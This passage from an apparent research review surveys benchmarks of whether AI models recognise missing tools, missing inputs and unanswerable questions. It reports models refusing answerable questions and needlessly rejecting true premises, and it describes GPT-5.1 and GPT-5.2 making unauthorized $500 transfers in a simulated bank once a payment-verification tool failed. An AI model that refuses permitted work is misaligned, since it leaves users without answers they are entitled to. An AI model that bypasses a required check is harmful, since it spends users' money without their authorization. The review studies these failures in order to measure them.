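| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 58.4% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

The two models that stopped most often also completed the fewest original tasks. They may stop somewhat too readily, but the success rate cannot show this because it does not separate mistaken stops from other failures.

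Model size and reasoning had mixed effects. In a separate comparison of Llama 3.1 models, the 405-billion-parameter version continued more often than the 70-billion-parameter one. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-122B's false continue rate from 72.4% to 57.8% but raised Qwen3.5-397B's from 40.0% to 44.7%.

### Splitting the work between two models

Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models, in which a planner breaks the task into steps and an executor calls the tools. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the false continue rate was 2.6%, compared with 57.8% for Qwen alone and 24.3% for GPT-OSS alone. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planner and GPT-5.5 as executor, it was 7.3%. The other six pairs ranged from 4.1% to 19.6%, and the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner notices missing tools because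 it has to list what the task requires before anything runs.

But the pairs attempted only infeasible tasks, so the test did not measure false abstention. Cheng and colleagues publish a combined score for each pair, but for the feasible tasks they use the executor's success rate alone, without the planner. They therefore assume that the planner never stops a task the executor could have completed. Running the pairs on the original tasks would show how much of the improvement comes from recognizing missing tools.

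### Infeasible tasks on a computer screen

An explicit instruction to check feasibility also makes a large difference for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) paired screenshots with instructions that contradicted themselves, such as clicking "delete" to save a file, or that did not match the screen, such as clicking a red button when every visible button was blue. GPT-5 stopped on 4.4% of the contradictory instructions and 1.1% of the mismatched ones. When the prompt asked it to check feasibility first, the rates rose to 50.6% and 48.4%, and its success on ordinary instructions stayed at 76.2%.

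Huang and colleagues also steered the hidden states of open models toward stopping whenever a detector found signs of a conflict. Together with the feasibility prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's rates from 9.4% to 84.2% and from 7.4% to 71.4%, while its success rate on ordinary instructions fell by only one percentage point. The test treats stopping as the only correct response to a mismatched instruction, although scrolling would sometimes be a reasonable first step, since a red button might appear further down the page.

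OSWorld, a widely used test of computer tasks, includes some that are infeasible. Agents' instructions often mention this possibility. For example, the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tell it to output a special marker if a task is infeasible. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used a separate checker that inspected the computer before another component acted. The checker refused 20 of 27 infeasible tasks and no feasible ones.

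The component that carried out the tasks never used its "fail" action in about 9,100 calls. In four of the seven infeasible tasks that the checker missed, the component correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was infeasible but went ahead anyway. Its prompt included an instruction not to second-guess the checker, so this is partly a result of the system's design.

### When the agent finds another way

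According to the checker's prompt in *CURA*, internet access and programming tools make most tasks possible, but "only as workarounds and not genuine success". Many of these tasks are therefore infeasible only under the rule that workarounds don't count. The checker did well partly because its prompt explained this rule.

FeasiGen has a related problem, because three models can all succeed with the same tool even when the task could be done without it. Of the 15 tasks in the sample that the annotators did not confirm as infeasible, eight still had a tool that could do the job. In one of these eight, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two more of the 15, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The other five were unclear.

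If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks have the wrong label. Even if GPT-5.5 carried on with all of them, they would account for only about five percentage points of its 23.5% false continue rate. Wrong labels matter more for the best pair, which carried on with only about 28 tasks. That pair probably stopped on some tasks that the remaining tools could have completed, and the test counted those stops as correct.

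Cheng and colleagues also report that models "correctly completed" between 223 and 678 of the infeasible tasks, and suggest that the models had memorized answers. These counts equal the number of tasks that each model went ahead with, so they are not evidence that the answers were right. In a manual check of 100 such cases, 91% of the answers came without a call to any required tool, which is consistent with either memorization or guessing.

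A fairer score would separate agents that invent a result from those that reach the goal another way. Suppose the shop's assistant can also search the customer's email, with permission. For the seven-month-old order, it could reply, "The order search doesn't go back that far, but your confirmation email says it shipped on May 6." A test that accepts only "STOP" would mark this reply wrong, even though it answers the question and tells the customer where the information came from.

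Liu and colleagues allow for workarounds when a tool fails. If the tool for forwarding email is broken, they expect the agent to read the message and send it as a new one if it can. But when a tool for verifying a payment was unavailable in one of their tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged the problem and then made unauthorized transfers of $500 in the simulated bank. The transfer tool still worked, but the user had not authorized a payment without the check. To score a workaround, a grader therefore needs to know both whether it worked and whether the agent had permission to use it.

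## What models know about their own inputs

An agent can tell from its list of tools what it can look up. A model that sees or hears needs similar knowledge about its senses. Suppose someone asks a kitchen assistant whether the kettle is whistling. To reply well, the assistant needs to know whether it has a microphone, whether a microphone can pick up whistling, and whether the microphone is working now. If it has only a camera, it should reply that it can't hear. If the microphone has failed, the lack of sound isn't evidence that the kettle is quiet.

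This knowledge can come from three sources, and each can mislead.

| Source | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | "AI assistants can only read text" | It may describe an older model |
| A description supplied at run time | "A microphone is connected" | The microphone may have failed since |
| Signals computed from the current input | The last ten seconds are silent | A quiet room and a dead microphone can sound the same |

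Training text is a good source of facts that do not change, such as that sound does not carry color, but a poor source of information about which inputs a particular system has. A run-time description can supply that information, but only if the description is true. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, a false line about an attachment was enough to make models describe images that nobody had sent.

### What year it is

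The date is a useful test because a model's training text and the description it receives at run time often imply different dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studies both sources, using two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. The first is to ask the model for the year. The second is to have it continue phrases such as "In 2019 there" and find the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" is more likely than "was" or "were".

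In 13 models without instruction training, the year implied by verb tense was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The stated year appeared later. Two OLMo 2 models gave different years for different prompts. After developers trained them on example replies, they always gave 2023, the year their training data ended. That is a poor estimate of the current year because people can use a model only after its training data ends, so the final year of the data is the earliest possible answer rather than the most likely one.

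Putting a different year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. A model told the year is 2040 may therefore answer "2040" when asked, yet still continue "In 2035 there" with "will". Retraining on examples with altered years made the tense match the target year in only one of eight models. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the year implied by tense, but not both together.

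A model's choice of verb tense after a short phrase is a habit of wording, so it does not prove that the model will reason wrongly about dates. But a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the model will use that year elsewhere. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that a mistaken sense of the date can also cause needless refusals. A model that treats 2023 as the present may reject a true premise about an election in 2026. A dated document in the context window would help, because it shows that the present is no earlier than that date.

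### What a photograph can carry

*MM-SAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models can recognize the limits of an input. It has 1,150 multiple-choice questions about images, all with an option to refuse. Refusing is the only right choice for 400 of them. Some of these are about sounds or smells, which a photograph can't capture. Others are about hidden or blurred details, objects that are not there, background facts, quantities that nobody could count from the image, or what happened before or after.

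GPT-4V refused 77.25% of these questions, while no open model refused more than about 38%. Choosing at random among the five options would give 20%, and Qwen-VL-Chat scored 18.9%. The published results combine all six kinds of question, so they do not show whether models were better at recognizing when no photograph could contain the answer than when a particular photograph lacked it. Wang and colleagues also warn that listing refusal as an option may have given the models a hint.

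Another 350 questions required recognizing things such as brands and landmarks. The image contained the evidence, but a model might not have learned what it showed. GPT-4V refused about 57 of these questions on average. When Wang and colleagues removed the refusal option, it answered 26% of the refused questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. It had therefore mostly refused questions it could not answer. InfMLLM-7B, an open model, got 42% of its refused questions right, so it had refused some that it could have answered.

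Telling GPT-4V to refuse when it did not know the answer raised its refusal rate on the 400 questions to 87%. The instruction also lowered its accuracy on basic questions, such as those about color, from 63.2% to 58.9%.

### Letters that arrive as word pieces

Text also loses information on its way into a language model, which receives a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens rather than the letters themselves. The word "strawberry" may arrive as two or three tokens. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) tests what this does to a model's grasp of how text looks and sounds. In its benchmark, H-Test, a model gets 50 short texts sorted into two groups and has to assign another text to one of them. In one task, the texts in group A contain a word in capitals or a stray capital letter. In another, their words rhyme. The prompt omits the rule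 because a model could otherwise recite a memorized spelling and apply the rule to it.

Six text-only models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. People scored perfectly. More examples made little difference, written reasoning mostly lowered scores, and training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task did not improve its scores significantly. Two newer models that also accept images did much better: Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2% and GPT-4o scored 75.0%. However, an open model with added vision reached only 54.9%. The ability to process images therefore does not explain the improvement, and Lee and Lim could not find the cause.

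Reasoning models have since overcome part of the problem by spelling words out. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, asked models to work out the final text from a log of keystrokes. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored zero, while GPT-5 scored 100% and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, scored 94%. R1 used about 2,100 tokens per question on these tasks, compared with 21 for V3. Accuracy also fell sharply when Hou and colleagues gave the reasoning model o4-mini a smaller budget. Long exact transformations remained hard even for GPT-5, which got only 40% of cipher tasks exactly right, although most of its output was close.

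Tokenization probably doesn't fully explain why models fail at letter tasks. *CharBench* (2025) found that how a tokenizer divides words mattered a good deal for some of these tasks and less for others. When *See the Text* (2025) replaced tokens with pictures of the text, accuracy at counting letters rose only from 58.0% to 63.8%. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), models that received the spelling of each token directly counted letters 14.8% better but never reversed a word correctly, and usually wrote it forwards instead.

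Researchers disagree about where models lose information about a token's letters. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a token's initial representation lacks most of its spelling, and the model rebuilds it in later layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that early layers often represent the letters quite well, but later computation does not use them reliably. In both accounts, the model represents at least part of the spelling internally.

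Counting letters differs from naming the color of a kettle outside the frame of an image. A token has a fixed spelling, so a model can use the input and its background knowledge to work out how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". It should spell the word out rather than abstain. But tokens do not record font, ink color or handwriting, and a model cannot recover them by reasoning. If a user types out a handwritten letter and asks about the handwriting, the model should reply that it has only the typed words.

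### Questions about touch and sight

Models' claims about their senses can depend on how someone asks. Lederman and Mahowald used questions about the senses as controls in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), a study of introspection. In the main experiment, they told two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them. They then steered the models' hidden states toward a concept such as "bread" and asked whether the models detected anything.

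Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, averaged over steering strengths. Neither model reported one when nothing had been injected. But Qwen often named the wrong concept, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it.

In the controls, Qwen was steered in the same way but told that the researcher could give it hands, a sense of touch, visual images or a view of the user's face through a camera, and had done so in half of the trials. It was then asked a question such as "Can you see my face right now?" At one combination of layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of its coherent replies and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Every false claim was less common at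 these settings than reports of real injections, but at many other layers Qwen was as likely to report an injection in a different model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself.

Steering had disturbed Qwen's processing and the prompt had suggested the experience, so these rates do not measure how often Qwen would claim to have hands in ordinary use. Without steering or a story suggesting such experiences, both models denied that they could smell or hear things, had a physical form, or knew what the user looked like. Qwen claimed to remember earlier conversations, while Llama denied it. But Lederman and Mahowald asked each of these plain questions only once without steering.

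A model that correctly says it cannot hear may have learned that answer from training text alone, and the answer would become false once a developer connected a microphone. Outdated self-descriptions may also explain why some audio models said they had no access to a recording they had received, though nobody has traced those replies to training text. A better test would be to ask the model with the microphone connected and again with it disconnected, and check whether its answer changes.

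### Knowing what one knows

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including one they call knowledge boundary. A model answers a hard question, often a scientific one, then receives another: "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" It earns credit if it was right and replies yes, or if it was wrong and replies no:

score = (right and "yes" + wrong and "no") / all questions

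This score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 20% of them right and always replies "no" scores 80%, even though its replies don't distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model that gets 60% right and always replies "yes" scores 60%. Reporting the rate of "yes" separately for right and wrong answers would avoid this problem.

Another part of the test, called minimal self, is more relevant to inputs. One question is whether a model could better persuade someone through thoughtful messages or through its beauty. The correct answers to questions like this can change as models' abilities change. For example, a question about watching someone's face would need a different answer for a model with a camera.

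Li and colleagues report that even the weakest of three groups of people scored 50.6% above the median model on self-awareness. This comparison leaves out minimal self and one other ability, but includes knowledge boundary and a test of recognizing one's own writing, for which they set people's score at 100%. It therefore gives little evidence about how well models know their own limits. The knowledge-boundary questions also do not test whether models notice that an input is missing or broken.

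### Training on facts about a model's own processing

A developer can check some facts about a model's processing exactly. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, October 2026), named after the human sense of where one's limbs are, uses such facts as training material. The models in the study are mixtures of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A typical training question is which expert the router at layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Other questions cover which next word had the highest probability, how uncertain the model was, or what an intermediate layer would have predicted.

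The correct answers change as training changes the model, so Geiping never stores them. Instead, while the model processes a question, the software records what the router or output layer does and uses that as the label for the same run. A stored label might describe a state that no longer occurs, and the model could then learn it only by guessing from the wording. To further discourage guessing, training gives less weight to questions that could be answered correctly from a table of the most common answer for each word and layer.

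Training began with fixed question templates, then used conversations that the model had partly written. The table shows results for LFM2.5-8B, the main model, after both stages.

| Question | Trained model | Lookup table | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 62.8% | 19.0% | 3.1% |
| What was the likeliest next word, other than the one that followed? | 67.9% | 14.1% | below 0.01% |
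| How uncertain was the next-word prediction? | 53.8% | 21.8% | 5.6% |
| What share of the weight did the top expert get? | 8.4% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

The model also named the top expert correctly in 44.7% of the cases that the lookup table got wrong, so it had learned more than which expert usually handles each word. But when two experts were nearly tied, tiny rounding differences determined which ranked first, so the model could identify the pair but only guess the order. It also barely learned to report how much weight the top expert received.

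Training had mixed effects on other claims the models made about themselves. They were less likely to claim human attributes, such as having a toothbrush. But the version trained on next-word questions reported injected thoughts in 34.9% of trials without an injection, up from zero, and in only 20.6% of trials with one. The version trained on routing questions rejected 65.1% of a small set of ill-posed questions after both stages, down from 83.7%. That set seems to have had only 43 questions, so the drop could be partly chance. Still, a model that learns to answer unusual questions about itself may also become more likely to answer unanswerable ones, so training should include some unanswerable questions.

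### Could the same method cover inputs?

None of Geiping's questions concerns the condition of an input, but the method could plausibly extend to it, though this is only a proposal. The software that prepares an input already handles many of the facts needed, including the size of an image, the length of a recording and the number of tokens it cut from a document. Developers could turn these facts into questions with labels that take almost no effort to produce. Ahmed and colleagues' training on blank images is a simple precedent, since they blanked the images themselves and so knew the right reply.

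The choice of expert happens inside the model, but software may shorten an input before the model receives it. By the data processing inequality, no training can then enable the model to recover information about the original that is absent from what it received. A model can learn to report a cut in a document or recording only if the cut leaves a sign. A recording cut off mid-word has such a sign, but one cut off during a pause may not. With images, a model might learn to tell the size of the picture it received but not that of the original, because a shrunken photograph and one that was always small can look identical.

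Some facts therefore have to come from the software, either in a notice or through a tool that looks them up. Training would be more useful for conditions that leave traces in the input, such as blur, noise or an abrupt ending. It would need its own version of the lookup table, because a model that always reports 30 seconds may do well if most clips last 30 seconds. A model that combined the software's information with what it learned in training could tell someone who photographed a kettle's label, "The app shrank your photograph, and I can't read the label at this size. The original may be sharp enough."

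## How to test whether a model tells the two apart

Many tests treat a correction, a refusal and "I don't know" as the same thing, so a model can pass them by declining every question it should decline and still mislead people. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a judging prompt with the example question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" The prompt accepts "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an appropriate abstention, although that reply doesn't correct the belief that some leopards have wings.

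### What an abstention count leaves out

Suppose a test has 100 questions with false premises and 100 whose answers the input doesn't determine. The table shows a hypothetical model's replies.

| Questions | "That premise is false" | "The input does not settle this" | Gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a false premise | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 undeterminable from the input | 10 | 60 | 30 |

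The model declined 150 of the 200 questions, so its abstention recall is 75%. It gave the right reason for 30 + 60 = 90 of them, which is 60% of its abstentions and 45% of all the questions. After the other 60 abstentions, 50 people with a false premise would look for more evidence, and 10 people would hear that their premise was false when it might have been true.

The overall share of right reasons can still be higher for a model that doesn't tell the two apart. A model that replied "The input does not settle this" to everything would have an abstention recall of 100% and give the right reason for half of the questions, more than the invented model's 45%. Reporting the two groups separately shows the difference, because the invented model gives the right reason for 30% of one group and 60% of the other, while the model with the fixed reply does so for 0% and 100%.

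A single figure can also work if it is the difference between the two groups in how often a model calls a premise false. This difference is 30% − 10% = 20 percentage points for the invented model and zero for the fixed reply. PECS, the score for the physics videos, uses a similar subtraction.

### Asking models to name the problem

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) scores both the decision to refuse and the reason for refusing. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions that leading models could all answer correctly from a supplied passage. Four language models then altered the question or the passage, each time following one of 176 instructions. All four models checked every result, and the researchers kept only the items that all four approved. The final set has 1,600 items, and a second set of 1,506 uses ten passages per question.

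| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question is what "the bat" weighs, and the passage mentions a baseball bat and an animal |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question is who runs the company, and the passage describes only its products |
| False premise | The question is why the Mars division failed, and the company has no such division |
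| Wrong level of detail | The question is the average salary, and the passage gives two salaries out of fifty |
| Not a factual question | The question is whether a stock is a good investment, and the passage gives only its price |

Each category has three intensities. At low intensity, the question still has an answer, and the model should give it. At medium and high intensity, the model should reply with the category's code. The prompt lists and explains the codes, so the test does not measure whether a model would abstain without being prompted to.

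On the single-passage set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused. But when it correctly refused, it chose the right code only 54.1% of the time, so it named the problem in about 52% of the unanswerable questions. It also refused 62.8% of the questions that still had an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, naming the problem in 73.0% of the unanswerable questions. With ten passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%.

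The models often answered "missing information" even when the problem was something else. GPT-4o correctly identified the problem 98.2% of the time when information was missing, but less than 52% of the time in every other category. This pattern resembles the results of the model with the fixed reply.

RefusalBench's instructions may have caused some of this confusion. They define a false premise as one "contradicted by or unsupported by the context" and tell models to prefer the false-premise code when several could apply. If a passage never mentions a Mars division, a model that follows the instructions must label the premise false, even though the company may well have one. The benchmark therefore cannot cleanly separate false premises from unsupported ones.

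Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in *HopRefusalBench*. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, 889 unanswerable questions that take two to five steps to work through. The models could search Wikipedia and replied in their own words, and no prompt mentioned refusing. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason on only 42.9% of the questions. When the models did decline, they gave the right reason between 84.7% and 98.4% of the time. GLM-5.1 declined only 125 questions but gave the right reason for 123 of them.

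The prompts probably explain much of this difference. A model that has just read a list of faults may refuse on a vague suspicion and then have to pick a code. Without such a list, a model may decline only after it has found a specific problem. The two tests also use different questions and categories, so a fair comparison would give the same questions to the same models with both prompts.

### Separating what is true from what the input shows

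A better test would independently vary whether a claim is true and whether the input can reveal it. For example, the model could be asked "Is the kettle red?" about a kettle that is either red or white. It would receive either a color photograph of the kettle or an audio recording of it boiling.

| | Photograph | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is red | "Yes." | "A recording does not show color. A photograph would." |
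| The kettle is white | "No, it is white." | "A recording does not show color. A photograph would." |

The claim is false throughout the bottom row, but only the photograph justifies a "no". A question can also presuppose the claim, as in "Is the red kettle's lid open?" The model should then correct the premise when given the photograph of the white kettle, but the recording provides no evidence either way.

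With this question alone, a model could score perfectly on the recordings by declining whenever it receives sound. The test therefore also needs a question that only the recording can answer, such as "Is the kettle whistling?" The photograph can't settle this as long as it shows steam whether or not the kettle is whistling. This makes eight combinations of question, true answer and input.

A model that applies the closed-world rule says "yes" if it detects what the question asks about and "no" otherwise. It gets the four answerable combinations right and the other four wrong, so it scores 50%. A grader who marked its answers only by whether each claim was true would also accept "no" for the two false claims about things the input could not reveal, and would give it 75%.

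The questions should be about a particular kettle, because a model may know general facts without any input. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test that withheld the evidence for claims. The paper did not count every definite verdict as a clear error, because a model might have answered from memory.

For simple physics problems, there is an exact rule for whether an input can reveal an answer. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, list every possible world that fits the observations so far. The question is settled if all of these worlds give the same answer:

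|{y(w) : w ∈ W}| = 1

Here W is the set of worlds that remain possible, y(w) is the answer in world w, and the bars denote the number of different answers. In one of their problems, a block slides after a push of fixed strength. If the friction is known, the distance is proportional to 1/m², where m is the block's mass. Suppose the block would slide 2 meters if its mass is 1 kg and 0.5 meters if its mass is 2 kg, and these are the only possible masses. It will pass a mark at 0.4 meters in both worlds, so no further measurement is necessary. It will pass a mark at 1 meter only if its mass is 1 kg, so answering that question requires measuring the mass.

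### Changing one thing at a time

Two further checks use the kettle example. In the first, the tester changes the world but not the input, replacing the red kettle with a white one and giving the model the same recording. The model's reply should not change.

A model has no way to react to a change that does not reach it, so this check mainly tests the answer key and the setup. Suppose the model hears the recording and says "yes" with probability a and "no" with probability b. It is right with probability a if the kettle is red and b if it is white. Averaged over the two worlds, its accuracy is

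(a + b) / 2 ≤ 1/2

No model can do better than chance by giving definite answers here, so the answer key should give them no credit. If a model does score above 50% over many kettles, it is probably getting the color some other way, perhaps from a file name such as "red-kettle.wav".

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for agents and test it with database records. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request presupposes that only one reservation fits the name. They varied whether this was true and what the search returned. The table shows how often agents acted without asking first, over 16 such tasks. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

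| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every match | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Every match | 20% | 0% |
| Two | The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |

In the third row, nothing in the tool's description suggested that the search might be incomplete, so an agent that trusted it had no reason to ask. That is a fault in the tool. In the fourth row, the note showed that the claim was open. The newest models usually didn't act on it, but the earlier ones acted about as often as before.

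The second check supplies a better input about the same situation. After the model declines to name the kettle's color from the recording, it receives the photograph and should answer. A model that has only learned to decline will fail this check.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) applies this check to street scenes. Its test, DriveAnswer, pairs each question with one set of camera images that is enough to answer it and another that lacks something necessary, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. Gemma-4-12B answered 67.3% of the questions correctly with sufficient images and abstained on 69.5% with insufficient ones, but it did both for only 44.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of the questions about motion correctly when it had enough images, but it handled both versions correctly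 for only 1.1% of them.

Training on both versions raised the share of questions for which a model did both to 81.2% for Gemma, and from 17.4% to 82.9% for Qwen, across all the main question types.

Saha and colleagues found the opposite failure. When they gave six open models the measurement that a problem had been missing, four still replied "undetermined" almost every time. The best model answered only 34.6% of these questions correctly. The models also did poorly when they received every physical value as a number, so some may have been unable to do the calculation.

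*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes a system that looks specifically at the relevant part of a photograph before declining to answer, which turns some abstentions into supported answers.

### Rules for building the test

Researchers should first check whether the question or the input alone gives away the label, as He and Chen did for VAD-R. A text-only comparison is useful even when a task seems to require the image. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), models estimated real-world measurements from single photographs. The large vision-language models beat ChatGPT 5.5, which was given only the text, on one set of photographs but not on the other.

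Models should reply in their own words, without a prompt that mentions abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that instructions about how to format an abstention changed how often models abstained, while the confidence threshold in the prompt did not have the intended effect. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made models abstain more, but with one format their abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points.

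A separate grader can sort the free replies by type. Asking the tested model to label each question first can do harm, as a failed labeling prompt for a small text model showed. Madhusudhan and colleagues detected abstentions by searching for set phrases, which would not be enough here, because a reply such as "There is no kettle" may contain none of those phrases. A grader that reads for meaning also makes mistakes. The one used for HopRefusalBench agreed with people on 75 of 86 replies.

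A test should pair each answerable question with a similar unanswerable one and give credit only when the model handles both correctly. In the test by Saha and colleagues, a model that always decides it has enough evidence makes the right decision half the time but never gets a whole pair right. Pixtral decided it had enough evidence 97.6% of the time and got no image pair right. HopRefusalBench has no answerable questions, so it cannot show whether a model with a high score also refuses questions it could answer.

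Natural inputs also matter, because switching from synthesized to human speech reversed one conclusion about audio systems. Madhusudhan and colleagues made many of their questions unanswerable by masking, cropping or blurring images, which removes the evidence but can leave visible traces. DriveAnswer instead uses unedited camera frames and varies which ones the model receives. It is harder to be sure what is missing from natural inputs, so it makes sense to develop a test on edited items and confirm the results on natural ones.

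The grader should also check that the model names the missing evidence in its stated reason. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses one judging prompt to check whether a model noticed the missing condition and another to check whether it abstained.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested models' claims that their input was insufficient by supplying the missing input. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, named a film's genres from either its poster or its plot summary and stated whether that was enough. When they said it was not, adding the other input changed their answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But of all the cases in which the answer changed, they had called the first input insufficient in a median of only 13.9%. A changed answer does not prove that the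 first input was insufficient, because the model may have misread it.

A stricter version of the test supplies exactly what the model's response identifies as missing. If a model responds that a photograph is too dark to show the kettle's color, the experimenter can provide a well-lit one. If the model still declines to name the color, either its explanation was wrong or it cannot use the new evidence.

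### When people disagree about the label

These tests depend on correct labels, and checkers can disagree about them. The four models that checked RefusalBench's single-passage items had pairwise kappa scores of 0.06 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Requiring unanimous approval removes the items that any of them doubted, but not the mistakes that all four share. A human expert then approved 93.1% of a sample of 180 items. If the other 6.9% are mislabeled, a perfect model would score only about 93%, and small differences between the best models would mean little.

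Human reviewers can do better on some material. For *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), two reviewers checked 128 examples that call for a refusal. They agreed that the evidence was insufficient in every example and that each explanation of what was missing was sound.

Other disagreements can arise without anyone making a mistake. The six scenarios used by Kirichenko and colleagues overlap, so one question can have two right labels. Evidence can also be partial, as in the "guessable" video questions from Zhang and colleagues. Models reached the answer that the visible clues suggest on 76.8% of these questions with the video and 47.6% without it. The clues are therefore informative, and a properly hedged guess deserves credit.

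Nguyen and colleagues leave out cases that remain ambiguous after review. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but people often ask about borderline cases. Testers could instead keep these cases in a separate group and record how the annotators split. Suppose seven of ten annotators say the kettle in a dim photograph is red, and three say they can't tell. The grader could then accept either "It looks red, but the light is poor" or a request for a brighter photograph.

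### Which parts researchers have tried

| Part of the design | Published use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the type of reply | Muhamed and colleagues, with codes; Xie and colleagues, with free replies | Free replies about photographs and sound, with answerable questions included |
| Varying truth and visibility separately | Zhao and colleagues, with database records | The same claim across a photograph and a recording |
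| Changing the world behind an identical input | Zhao and colleagues, as a proof and with near-identical search results | Using the check to find leaks in tests with images and sound |
| Supplying a better input | Nguyen and colleagues, Saha and colleagues and Javadov and colleagues | Supplying exactly what the model said was missing |
| Handling disputed labels | Excluding the items, or giving partial evidence its own label | Grading replies against the split among annotators |

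A first version of the combined test could be fairly small. Fifty objects, each with the eight combinations described for the kettle, would give 400 items. Each pairing of true or false with visible or hidden would have 100. If the items were independent, 100 items per group would be enough to estimate a model's success rate in each group to within about 10 percentage points.
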